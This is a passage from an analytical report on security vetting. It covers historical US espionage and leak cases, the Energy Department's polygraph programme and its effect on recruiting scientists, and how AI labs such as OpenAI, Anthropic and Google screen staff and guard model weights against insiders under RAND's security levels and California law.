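His unit did not expose Teixeira. The documents he leaked spread from his small chat group to larger sites, journalists noticed them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him within days. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

### Two cases from 2025 and 2026

Nathan Laatsch, who pleaded guilty in 2026 to attempted espionage, was a computer specialist in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that looks for insider threats. According to the Justice Department, he offered secrets to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. He copied classified material by hand and carried the notes out of the building. The FBI had received a tip about the offer, and an undercover agent posed as a representative of the foreign government. Nothing in the public record suggests that vetting had raised any concern about him.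 He had joined DIA in 2019, and no search of financial or criminal records would reveal a change in his political views.

Abouzar Rahmati, a contractor for the Federal Aviation Administration, pleaded guilty in April 2025 to acting as an agent of Iran. According to the Justice Department, he had lied about his service in Iran's Revolutionary Guard to get work as a government contractor. His job was not in intelligence, so his checks were probably lighter than Montes's. American investigators cannot simply ask Iran for military records, so his lie was much harder to check than an old debt. The public account does not include how the FBI found him.

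### Cases where vetting helped

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. In routine polygraph tests in late 1995, he reacted to questions about hidden contact with a foreign intelligence service, and an examiner suspected him of controlling his breathing to distort the results. The results led investigators to his travel and bank records, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. He had spied for a little over two years, compared with almost nine for Ames and 16 for Montes.

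Ames had reacted to similar questions five and ten years earlier, but the CIA wasted those leads. The main difference in Nicholson's case was that investigators quickly followed up the polygraph lead by examining his money and travel. The CIA and the FBI had begun to search for spies together more energetically in the early 1990s, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General credits that effort with the prosecutions of both men.

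Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver to seek a government job, and he hid those contacts on his CIA application forms and in screening interviews. He never gained access to secrets and was sentenced to four years in prison. This was a clear success for applicant screening, because he would have started his career as a Chinese agent. The public record does not show whether a polygraph, an interview or a tip from elsewhere first exposed him, so the success can't be credited to any one check.

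Edward Lee Howard's case shows that a check can find a problem without preventing serious harm. The CIA hired Howard in 1981 and told him about its operations in Moscow, where it planned to send him. In 1983 his admissions in a polygraph session suggested he was unsuitable, and the CIA abruptly dismissed him. He grew bitter, and according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence he decided in late 1984 to take revenge by betraying CIA operations to the KGB. He escaped FBI surveillance in September 1985 and settled in the Soviet Union.

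The polygraph had identified a man who should not have had those secrets, but he already knew them, and losing his job gave him a motive. The CIA might have avoided the damage if it had finished its checks before briefing him or handled his departure more carefully.

The case files also contain some evidence that polygraphs deter spies. Ames said he might not have started in 1985 if he had known he would face a test the next year. The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General cites a review of four other spies, all of whom had feared the polygraph and would not have applied for jobs that required one. Caught spies have little reason to exaggerate the polygraph's effect, but they may be wrong about what they would have done. Fear also fades once someone passes. Ames said passing in 1986 gave him confidence, and the KGB's advice was to relax.

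### Where the checks failed

The failures fall into four types. The employer found nothing because there was nothing to find, found a problem and accepted it, found a problem that was never passed to the people who could act on it, or cleared someone who became a threat only later. Most cases involve more than one type.

| Person | Nothing to find at hiring | Found but accepted | Found but not passed on | Turned after clearance |
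|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Drinking, security breaches, polygraph reactions, wealth | Co-workers' remarks did not reach the polygraph examiner | Yes, after 23 years |
| Hanssen | Probably | Warning signs in 1996 | Brother-in-law's report, security breaches | Yes, after three years |
| Montes | No, she was already a spy | False statements | No clear example inside DIA | After her first clearance, before DIA hired her |
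| Teixeira | No | School incident | Supervisors' warnings | Yes, within about a year |
| Laatsch | Apparently | None known | None known | Apparently, after about five years |
| Rahmati | No, he hid his military service | None known | None known | No, he lied to get the work |

Some of these classifications are debatable. "Found but accepted" can describe a reasonable decision, such as clearing Teixeira despite what he said at 16, or a poor one, such as leaving Ames in his job in 1984. Hanssen's fascination with espionage might count as something vetting could have found if the FBI had given applicants a thorough psychological assessment, although nobody has shown that one would have picked him out.

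Better checks at hiring would have done little to stop Ames, and probably little to stop Hanssen. In both cases, as with Teixeira, someone inside the organisation later saw behaviour that justified closer attention. Each employer needed one place to collect such reports, and someone with the authority to restrict access before anyone could prove a crime.

Routine vetting did not catch Ames, Hanssen, Montes or Teixeira. Information from inside the foreign services that Ames and Montes spied for helped the FBI identify them. The FBI also received outside information that named Hanssen, and Teixeira's own readers made his leak public. An organisation that relies on such information may wait many years for it.

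### What famous cases leave out

The public hears about insiders who pass vetting and do great damage, but almost never about applicants who were rejected. The CIA denied 8.5% of its clearance cases in 2015, and nobody held a public inquiry into whether any of those people would have become spies. Shriver is known only because prosecutors charged him, since applicants who give up after a hard interview leave no public record.

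The missing cases make it impossible to calculate a failure rate. Suppose 100 would-be spies apply to one agency and its vetting stops 90 of them, while ten apply to another agency whose vetting stops none. Each agency ends up with ten spies, and if both later catch them all, their known cases look the same even though only the first agency's vetting stopped anyone.

The table can therefore show how vetting fails, but not how often, or which type of failure is most common. Governments commission long inquiries mainly after long and damaging betrayals, so a spy who is reported by colleagues in his first month and quietly dismissed will not appear in it.

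Hindsight distorts the cases in another way. An inquiry starts with a known spy and works backwards, so drunken lunches and odd remarks look like missed warnings. The people looking for the spy at the time saw the same signs in many others. In 1988, after reviewing 90 employees in one office in search of a possible Soviet agent, a CIA investigator came up with ten suspects. He told colleagues there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

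## What vetting does to recruiting and keeping scientists

Employers also lose loyal people who fail a check, give up waiting for it or refuse to take it, and famous spy cases don't show these losses. Losing scientists is a particular worry because they are hard to replace. The fullest record of how scientists react to vetting comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, where the Energy Department began polygraph screening in 1999.

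### Who had to take the test

The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had tried polygraph screening and dropped it in 1953. It did so because false positives hurt "employee morale, personnel recruitment, lab and public relations", according to *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), the record of a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources.

Screening returned after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets and Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, came under suspicion. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

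| Date | Decision or proposal | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes adding contractors' staff | About 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress widens the programme | About 13,000 |
| December 1999 | The energy secretary says a smaller group is enough | About 800 |
| October 2000 | Congress widens it again | Up to 20,000 or more |
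| September 2003 | The deputy secretary proposes a cut | About 4,500, plus random tests from a pool of 6,000 |
| October 2006 | The department ends general screening | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Sources differ on how many people the early polygraph screening covered. The National Research Council put the first programme at about 1,300 people. Those covered weren't necessarily tested. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the Council's polygraph committee, told the Senate hearing that the government had suspended the 2000 policy until his committee reported. Many of the scientists who objected were therefore probably reacting to the prospect of a test.

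The department used the counterintelligence-scope test, and examiners could not ask "lifestyle" questions about matters such as drugs. The programme therefore provides no evidence on how scientists respond to more intrusive interviews.

### What the scientists objected to

More than 300 weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against polygraph tests (Saldarini, 1999, *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized*). Staff wore buttons reading "Just say no to Polygraphs" (Widener, 2000, *New polygraph law may mean tests for thousands of lab employees*). A panel of senior scientists and engineers found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that the tests could tell subversives from loyal staff (Sandia National Laboratories, 1999, *Polygraphs and Security*).

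Most objections were that the polygraph lacked scientific support or that it was insulting. In *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* (Hoffman, 2000), the physicist Sidney Drell, who advised the government on nuclear weapons, said that the department was asking people who rely on data to stake their careers on an unvalidated instrument. Others resented having to prove their loyalty after years of weapons work. A House intelligence panel found that attitudes at the laboratories ranged from rationally negative to "irrationally negative", although the panel thought the polygraph useful.

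The Department of Energy received 105 written comments on its first polygraph rule and heard 87 people at public hearings, according to its *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999). Many predicted that the laboratories would struggle to hire and keep good scientists, and that the nuclear arsenal would eventually suffer. People who comment on a proposed rule are mostly those who feel strongly about it, so their predictions can't substitute for a survey. There seems to be no published staff survey from these years that asked whether the polygraph would make people leave.

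The department replied that its hiring problems were older than the polygraph, and that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency recruited excellent scientists despite testing them. The first point is right, since an official commission described the department as being in a "war for talent" with private companies in March 1999, the month screening began. The second is weaker, because scientists who apply to the CIA know about the polygraph and can apply elsewhere if they dislike it, whereas the weapons scientists had taken their jobs before the department imposed the test.

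### Losses that anyone counted

The public record contains very few resignations or job refusals attributed to the polygraph. Hoffman wrote that "several scientists" had abandoned weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999, but gave no number, names or reasons. In 2003 the deputy energy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told the Senate hearing that he knew of "a couple of instances" of people choosing other work within the weapons complex to avoid the test. He accepted that others had probably turned down jobs. McSlarrow was defending a version of the programme, and he would not have heard about an applicant who took a job in California instead, so his figure is a minimum.

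One Sandia scientist described resigning after managers suspended the scientist for publicly protesting against polygraphs. The laboratory lost this person over its handling of dissent, though the account gives only the scientist's side.

Morale at the US nuclear weapons laboratories clearly fell around 2000, but too much else went wrong at the same time to isolate the polygraph's effect. In 2000 two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and then reappeared. *Science and Security*, Baker and Hamilton's inquiry, described the incident's effect on morale and productivity as "devastating". Senator Pete Domenici said that year that morale at the three weapons laboratories was at an all-time low and that they were having great difficulty recruiting. He also blamed research cuts and limits on travel, according to the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development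 Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000). *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000) reports that when scientists resigned from a large laser project at Livermore, an official there blamed the budget and denied that security fears were the cause.

The polygraph was unlikely to be the main cause of the large losses that officials did measure. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recruitment and Retention of Scientific and Technical Personnel* (2001) reports that the department cut its own federal staff by about 24% between 1995 and 1998, before any screening, and that the cuts left gaps in technical areas. The same office reported in another audit that the department and its contractors in Nevada lost nearly half of their staff with experience of underground nuclear tests in about five years. The United States had stopped such tests in 1992, so many of these people had probably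 retired or moved to other work.

The collapse some commenters predicted had not happened by the middle of the decade. McSlarrow told senators in 2003 that he saw no sign that the workforce was not up to the task. GAO, the audit office of Congress, judged the weapons contractors' efforts to recruit and keep skilled staff generally effective (*National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2005). But by then the government had suspended the widest version of the programme and proposed a much smaller one, so this doesn't show that the laboratories could have tested 20,000 people without harm.

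The department could have measured the polygraph's effect on resignations fairly easily, because the rules covered some staff but not others who worked at the same sites under the same budgets and public criticism. If covered staff had resigned at a higher rate than these colleagues after 1999, but not before, the polygraph would have been the likely reason. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

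### The Hamre commission and the 2006 rule

In October 2000 the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a Commission on Science and Security at the laboratories. The commission reported in 2002 that relations between scientists and security staff had broken down badly. In a passage quoted by the National Research Council, it blamed polygraph screening for "severe morale problems". It wanted the department to use the polygraph chiefly as an investigative tool and to screen only people with access to the most sensitive secrets.

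Hamre's explanation was that the department had imposed security measures on everything, although only a few sensitive "islands" sat in an "ocean" of unclassified work. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that scientists will protect secrets if the rules are clear and they help to write them. He also warned that excluding them from these decisions could drive away top talent. The commission had visited the laboratories and talked to their staff, so its account of morale deserves weight, but its warning about departures was a judgement, and it gave no count of them.

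The Department of Energy at first proposed keeping its polygraph programme almost unchanged, even after the National Research Council's review. Most public comments were hostile, and managers at the weapons laboratories were among those worried about recruitment. McSlarrow then reviewed the policy and, in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (2003), explained the choice as a trade-off between protecting information and keeping the talented people who make it valuable.

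The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further than he had proposed. The department still reviewed the files of people in high-risk jobs every five years, but it would give a polygraph in only five situations:

- the review raised a concern about foreign ties that warranted a test
- the person was joining work for which another agency required a test
- another agency asked for a test before the person moved there
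- the department picked the person at random
- the department was investigating a specific incident

No official could refuse access because of a polygraph result alone. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether recruitment or resignations changed after the rule. Such a study would have been a second chance to measure the polygraph's effect.

### Why failure rates aren't a count of good people lost

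About a fifth of FBI applicants failed the polygraph in the years up to 2001. The Associated Press reported in January 2017 that about two in three applicants failed it at Customs and Border Protection, the American border agency. That was more than twice the average at other law enforcement agencies that supplied figures.

Not all of those people would have been good recruits. Later in 2017, the Homeland Security inspector general found that the border agency had spent about $5.1 million on more than 2,300 polygraph tests of applicants who had admitted to serious wrongdoing before the test began. According to the FBI's figures, most of the applicants who failed its polygraph also admitted to something.

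Some of those who admitted nothing were surely lying too, so the FBI probably failed far fewer honest people than its failure rate suggests. But a software company that doesn't care about past marijuana use would happily have hired some of the people the FBI disqualified for it, so an employer with different standards might count more of these failures as losses.

Changes in the pass rate are also hard to interpret. The border agency began trying a shorter polygraph test in 2017. If more people pass a new test, examiners may be failing fewer honest applicants or missing more liars. To find out which, the agency would have to check the backgrounds of people who passed each version and compare what turned up.

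### Slow checks and intrusive questions

The evidence that slow clearances drive away recruits is at least as good as the evidence that polygraphs do. Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore, said in 2000 that slow clearances, low morale and competition from nearby Silicon Valley were hurting recruitment. Some recruits had waited months because funding for clearances had been cut, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). Government Executive's *Nuclear security agency needs more scientists, GAO says* (2005) reported that the weapons sites still had trouble getting clearances on time. These accounts come from managers and auditors, and neither article gives the number of candidates who gave up.

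The laboratories have grown despite long waits. Los Alamos hired 2,500 people in 2023, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), and by then it was more worried about keeping staff than hiring them. The director of another laboratory said that staff were leaving disproportionately three to seven years after joining, long after the initial check is over.

An employer can shorten the wait by letting people start before their checks are complete, but it then has to restrict what they can see, which the CIA failed to do with Edward Lee Howard.

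Questions about drugs, sex, debt or mental health could plausibly deter many technical candidates. There seems to be no public count of scientists or engineers who withdrew because of such questions. Candidates seldom have to explain why they stopped replying, and an agency that doesn't ask will record only that they withdrew.

### Deterring the right people

Vetting deters some of the people it is meant to keep out. McSlarrow told senators that other agencies' polygraph screening had detected applicants sent by foreign governments, although he gave no numbers. So if applications rise after an employer drops a check, a few of the new applicants may be people the check was meant to keep out.

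At the same hearing, Bingaman guessed that the polygraph deterred as many people from working at the laboratories as it did spies. He admitted that he had no scientific basis for this, and McSlarrow admitted the same about his belief that the test deterred spies. But equal numbers would be surprising, because there are so few spies to deter.

Suppose a check puts off 5% of loyal applicants and half of the spies. If 1 applicant in 1,000 is a spy, the employer loses about 100 loyal applicants for each spy it deters. It loses about 1,400 if the rate is 1 in 14,000, which is roughly the ten-year rate of spying among people with Top Secret clearances. The true rate among applicants is unknown. It could be lower, since most known spies became spies after they were hired, or higher, since the record leaves out spies whom vetting kept away. The trade-off looks better if the aim is to keep out people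 who lie or steal, because they are much more common than spies.

An employer could learn more about who stays away in three ways:

- It could advertise similar jobs with and without a notice about vetting, choosing at random which advertisement carries it, and compare the number and quality of applicants.
- It could ask everyone who withdraws for the reason, in confidence and after the decision is final.
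- It could compare the quick record checks it had already run on people who withdrew with those on people who continued. If the two groups had similar records, the check was probably driving away ordinary candidates.

None of these would identify deterred spies, who are too rare and may have clean records, but they would show whether vetting mainly drives away weaker applicants or stronger ones. For most jobs, the effect on applicant quality is larger than the effect of deterring spies.

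### AI researchers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). A separate study found that 38% of researchers worldwide who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. AI companies don't publish the make-up of their own staff.

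The 70% includes naturalised Americans and people born in the United States who studied elsewhere, so it is not the share who are foreign nationals. But it means that how much vetting harms recruiting and retention depends heavily on which rule a lab or government chooses.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 700 were born or educated abroad, including 400 who are not American citizens. Fifty of the researchers, with the same mix of backgrounds as the whole group, can copy the model weights.

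| Rule | Researchers excluded |
|---|---|
| Nobody born or educated abroad may do research | 700 |
| Only citizens may do research | 400 |
| Everyone undergoes individual vetting, and 8.5% fail | 85 |
| Only citizens may hold the 50 jobs with access to weights | 20 |
| Only those 50 undergo individual vetting, and 8.5% fail | About 4 |

The 8.5% is the CIA's denial rate for 2015, the highest among the agencies with published figures that year, and a lab's rate could be very different. The table also leaves out people who would refuse vetting. If a tenth refused, the lab would lose up to another 100 researchers by vetting everyone, but only five by vetting the 50.

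A lab that required a government security clearance for all research would end up close to the second row, because normally only citizens can hold one. The requirement would screen researchers mostly by nationality rather than by trustworthiness.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days. There seems to be no public count of employees who left or candidates who turned down offers as a result, and such a short interruption would reveal little about the effects of a permanent ban.

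Just Security's article argues for individual vetting that becomes stricter as access becomes more sensitive, which is close to what Hamre recommended for the weapons laboratories. It argues this partly because of the risk that researchers will go to China, which actively recruits them. That risk is plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how many would go. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers in 2025 or 2026 about which checks they would accept.

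The weapons laboratories are an imperfect guide to how AI researchers would respond. Their staff already held clearances, and someone who wanted to design nuclear weapons had few other places to work. An AI researcher who dislikes one company's checks can often do nearly the same work for a competitor, so a lab that acts alone would probably lose more people than one whose rivals adopt the same rule. American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but long questionnaires, interviews with former spouses and searches of personal finances could also drive researchers to competitors.

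## What AI labs face and how they vet staff now

Many people at an AI lab have access to something a competitor or foreign government would want, but some of it is much harder to take out of the lab than the rest.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours. A lab that monitors its network has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size.

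Training methods are easier to take. They include ways of preparing data, the settings that make a large training run succeed and the results of failed experiments. A researcher may be able to explain an important idea in a few sentences, and no software can stop someone from remembering it. Staff often discuss plans, such as release dates and negotiations with governments, in meetings that a hidden microphone could record.

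The number of people a lab would have to vet therefore depends on what it wants to protect. In the hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, only 50 could copy the weights, but nearly all 1,000 would know some of the methods.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025 (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). Prosecutors allege that he hid the recorder in the room. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent. His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected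 of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge is not spying for a foreign state, and the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted the recordings for, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was installed. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which recorded him going in and checking behind the television. The complaint also cites his searches in a workplace tool for meeting rooms and calendars, and a second recorder in a bag that contained his wallet. OpenAI dismissed him and told reporters it had no indication that he had improperly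 accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

A court filing also describes regular contact between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The filing alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, he could have been spying for a government, gathering material for a future employer, or both.

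In October a judge ordered the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). In November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, half guaranteed by three friends (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Prosecutors then asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

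The case provides little evidence about whether vetting works, because OpenAI has not published what checks it made on him. It is also unclear whether his contact with the royal began before he was hired. If it began later, no check at hiring could have found it. The alleged scheme came to light because someone found the device, and cameras and search logs then helped identify a suspect.

### Theft for a company

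The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

From May 2022, Ding copied confidential text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and then founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

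Google noticed one upload in December 2023. Ding said he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier activity only after learning, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then found the other uploads, which had begun about 19 months before.

A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, since he seems to have started copying files about three years after he joined. A rule like Guideline L, which covers outside work, would at least have required him to declare the start-up or lie about it. The best chance to stop him sooner was to notice the uploads, but copying text through a notes program helped him avoid detection.

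Other disputes involve staff who move to a competitor. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so a researcher can usually change companies at once and use what they remember, as long as they don't take documents or trade secrets. A background investigator looking at someone who plans such a move would see an ordinary career.

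### Disclosure on grounds of conscience

Some staff disclose confidential material because they think the public or a regulator should know about it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The researchers' accusation and the company's account could both be true.

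In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a document about safety with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He had also written to the board that the company's protection against foreign theft was inadequate.

American law treats this kind of disclosure differently from the other two. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity from liability to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. A California law that took effect in 2026 also protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Neither law gives general permission to pass documents to a journalist.

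Vetting is a poor way to prevent such disclosures. A lab could reject applicants who have criticised previous employers, but it would then lose some of the people most likely to report a real danger. Offering staff a safe way to raise concerns would probably prevent more leaks.

But the motives can overlap. Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency employee who pleaded guilty in 2026, offered secrets to a foreign government because he disagreed with the US government. A security team can't assume that someone with political or moral objections would go only to a regulator.

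### What the companies say they do

Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company warned investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they joined, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

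The warning about false identities is plausible. An Arizona woman was sentenced to prison in 2025 for helping North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. Ordinary background checks suit this threat well, because school and residence records help confirm who an applicant is. An in-person interview and a careful check of documents would make such a deception harder still.

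Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Anthropic has also recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices. Meta has closed its superintelligence laboratory's building to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

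Hiring for this work has grown quickly. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data:

| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | No figure | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | No figure | No figure | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience, a US security clearance and skill with software that detects unusual behaviour and data leaving the company, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). In early 2024, OpenAI had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. Anthropic's insider-risk job includes conducting sensitive interviews.

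These figures show how much effort the companies are making but very little about the results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it rejects on security grounds, how many withdraw during the checks, or how many insiders its monitoring has caught. Companies also have an incentive to make their security sound thorough, although a company that lists its shares has to be careful about what it tells investors.

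Former OpenAI staff say the company worried less about security. According to AsiaOne, five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could access the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have protected the repository, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

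OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and its main repository does not contain the weights. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. The critics were anonymous and some had left the company, so their account may be out of date. Still, researchers who commented on the bugging case also called for tighter limits on staff access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

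Executives are a harder problem because the people who run security usually report to them. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the suspicion, China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not believe that anyone compromised company secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that approaches to executives rarely begin with a request for secrets. They may start with a business introduction or on a dating app, and by the time a security officer objects, the executive may be unwilling to listen. He recommends giving other people a way to intervene, which a company would have to set up in advance.

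### What security frameworks ask

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the most widely used scale for AI security. Its five levels are based on which attackers a lab at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
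| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, first appear at RAND's level 3. An employee who works for a capable foreign service belongs at levels 4 and 5. RAND's example of a level 5 attacker is a thousand specialists working for several years with a budget of $1 billion. Such an organisation can afford to bribe staff or to prepare a job candidate for years, and RAND lists bribery, extortion and planted candidates among the ways to steal weights.

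RAND recommends that labs run an insider threat programme and give fewer people access to the weights. It also recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, which means fewer people need strict vetting. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which is working out how a lab could reach the top security level, treats personnel security as one of its main subjects. At that level, a lab has to assume that one of its trusted people may be working for the attacker, so its other controls have to work even if vetting fails.

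Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from December 2026. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, another summary, puts both companies below level 3. The reports are mainly about hackers, but a lab below level 3 has also not reached the level meant to stop ordinary insiders.

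Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is unusually explicit about which insiders it tries to stop, and it requires stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Anthropic describes one stage, the ASL-3 standards, as meant to protect model weights from theft and make misuse harder. When it introduced these protections in May 2025, it said they included a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them.

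An earlier version of the policy required ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees, criminals and corporate spies. But it excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to the critical LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. The policy defined a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover the people best placed to steal the weights, or anyone working for a foreign state.

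The admission was reasonable, because few organisations can stop such people. The CIA took almost nine years to catch Ames. Readers of a lab's security commitments should check which insiders they cover, because a lab could meet its own standard while a foreign agent with legitimate access copied the weights.

### What the law allows

Labs can't copy all of the government's checks. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest a lie detector test, or to punish anyone for refusing one. The ban includes voice-stress analysers and similar devices that produce an opinion about a person's honesty, so it would probably cover many AI lie detectors too. Huxiu reports that some security advisers recommend polygraphs to technology companies, but an American lab could not lawfully use them to screen applicants.

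One exception to the Act lets an employer investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to what was lost and is reasonably suspected of involvement. The employer must explain its reasons in writing at least 48 hours beforehand, and it can't dismiss someone solely because of the result or a refusal. California also bars employers from demanding a test and requires them to tell the person in writing that they can refuse.

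Government agencies are exempt, and some can also test their contractors' staff. An agency might therefore require a lab engineer assigned to classified intelligence work to take a polygraph, but the lab could not ask a colleague to take one.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, allows background checks but regulates them closely. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation and way of life. Before ordering one, an employer has to tell the person in writing, name the firm and get written permission. The person can get a copy of the report, so a planted applicant could find out what the lab had learned.

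The employer must give this notice each time it orders a report, unless it suspects misconduct. That makes the government's kind of continuous vetting awkward. A lab that ordered monthly reports on 1,000 researchers would probably have to send 12,000 notices a year and get permission each time.

Other rules limit particular checks:

- **Criminal records:** a California employer normally can't ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer, and has to consider how the offence relates to the job.
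- **Credit reports:** California allows them only for certain jobs, but these include jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover most AI researchers.
- **Social media:** an employer generally can't ask for access to personal accounts, though it can read public posts.
- **Nationality:** federal law generally forbids employers to reject citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because of their citizenship status or national origin, unless a law or government contract requires it.

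A lab can therefore still use the sources that gave investigators the most information in Carney's 1996 study of background investigations, by questioning applicants, checking their credit and speaking to their former employers. It can also ask everyone, whatever their nationality, to report outside business interests and approaches by foreign officials.

A lab can't search the government's intelligence files itself, so it has no good way to learn that an applicant's reference works for a foreign intelligence service. Federal help could fill that gap. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 offered AI companies help with vetting, and in September the White House announced an accord with the industry and an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence".

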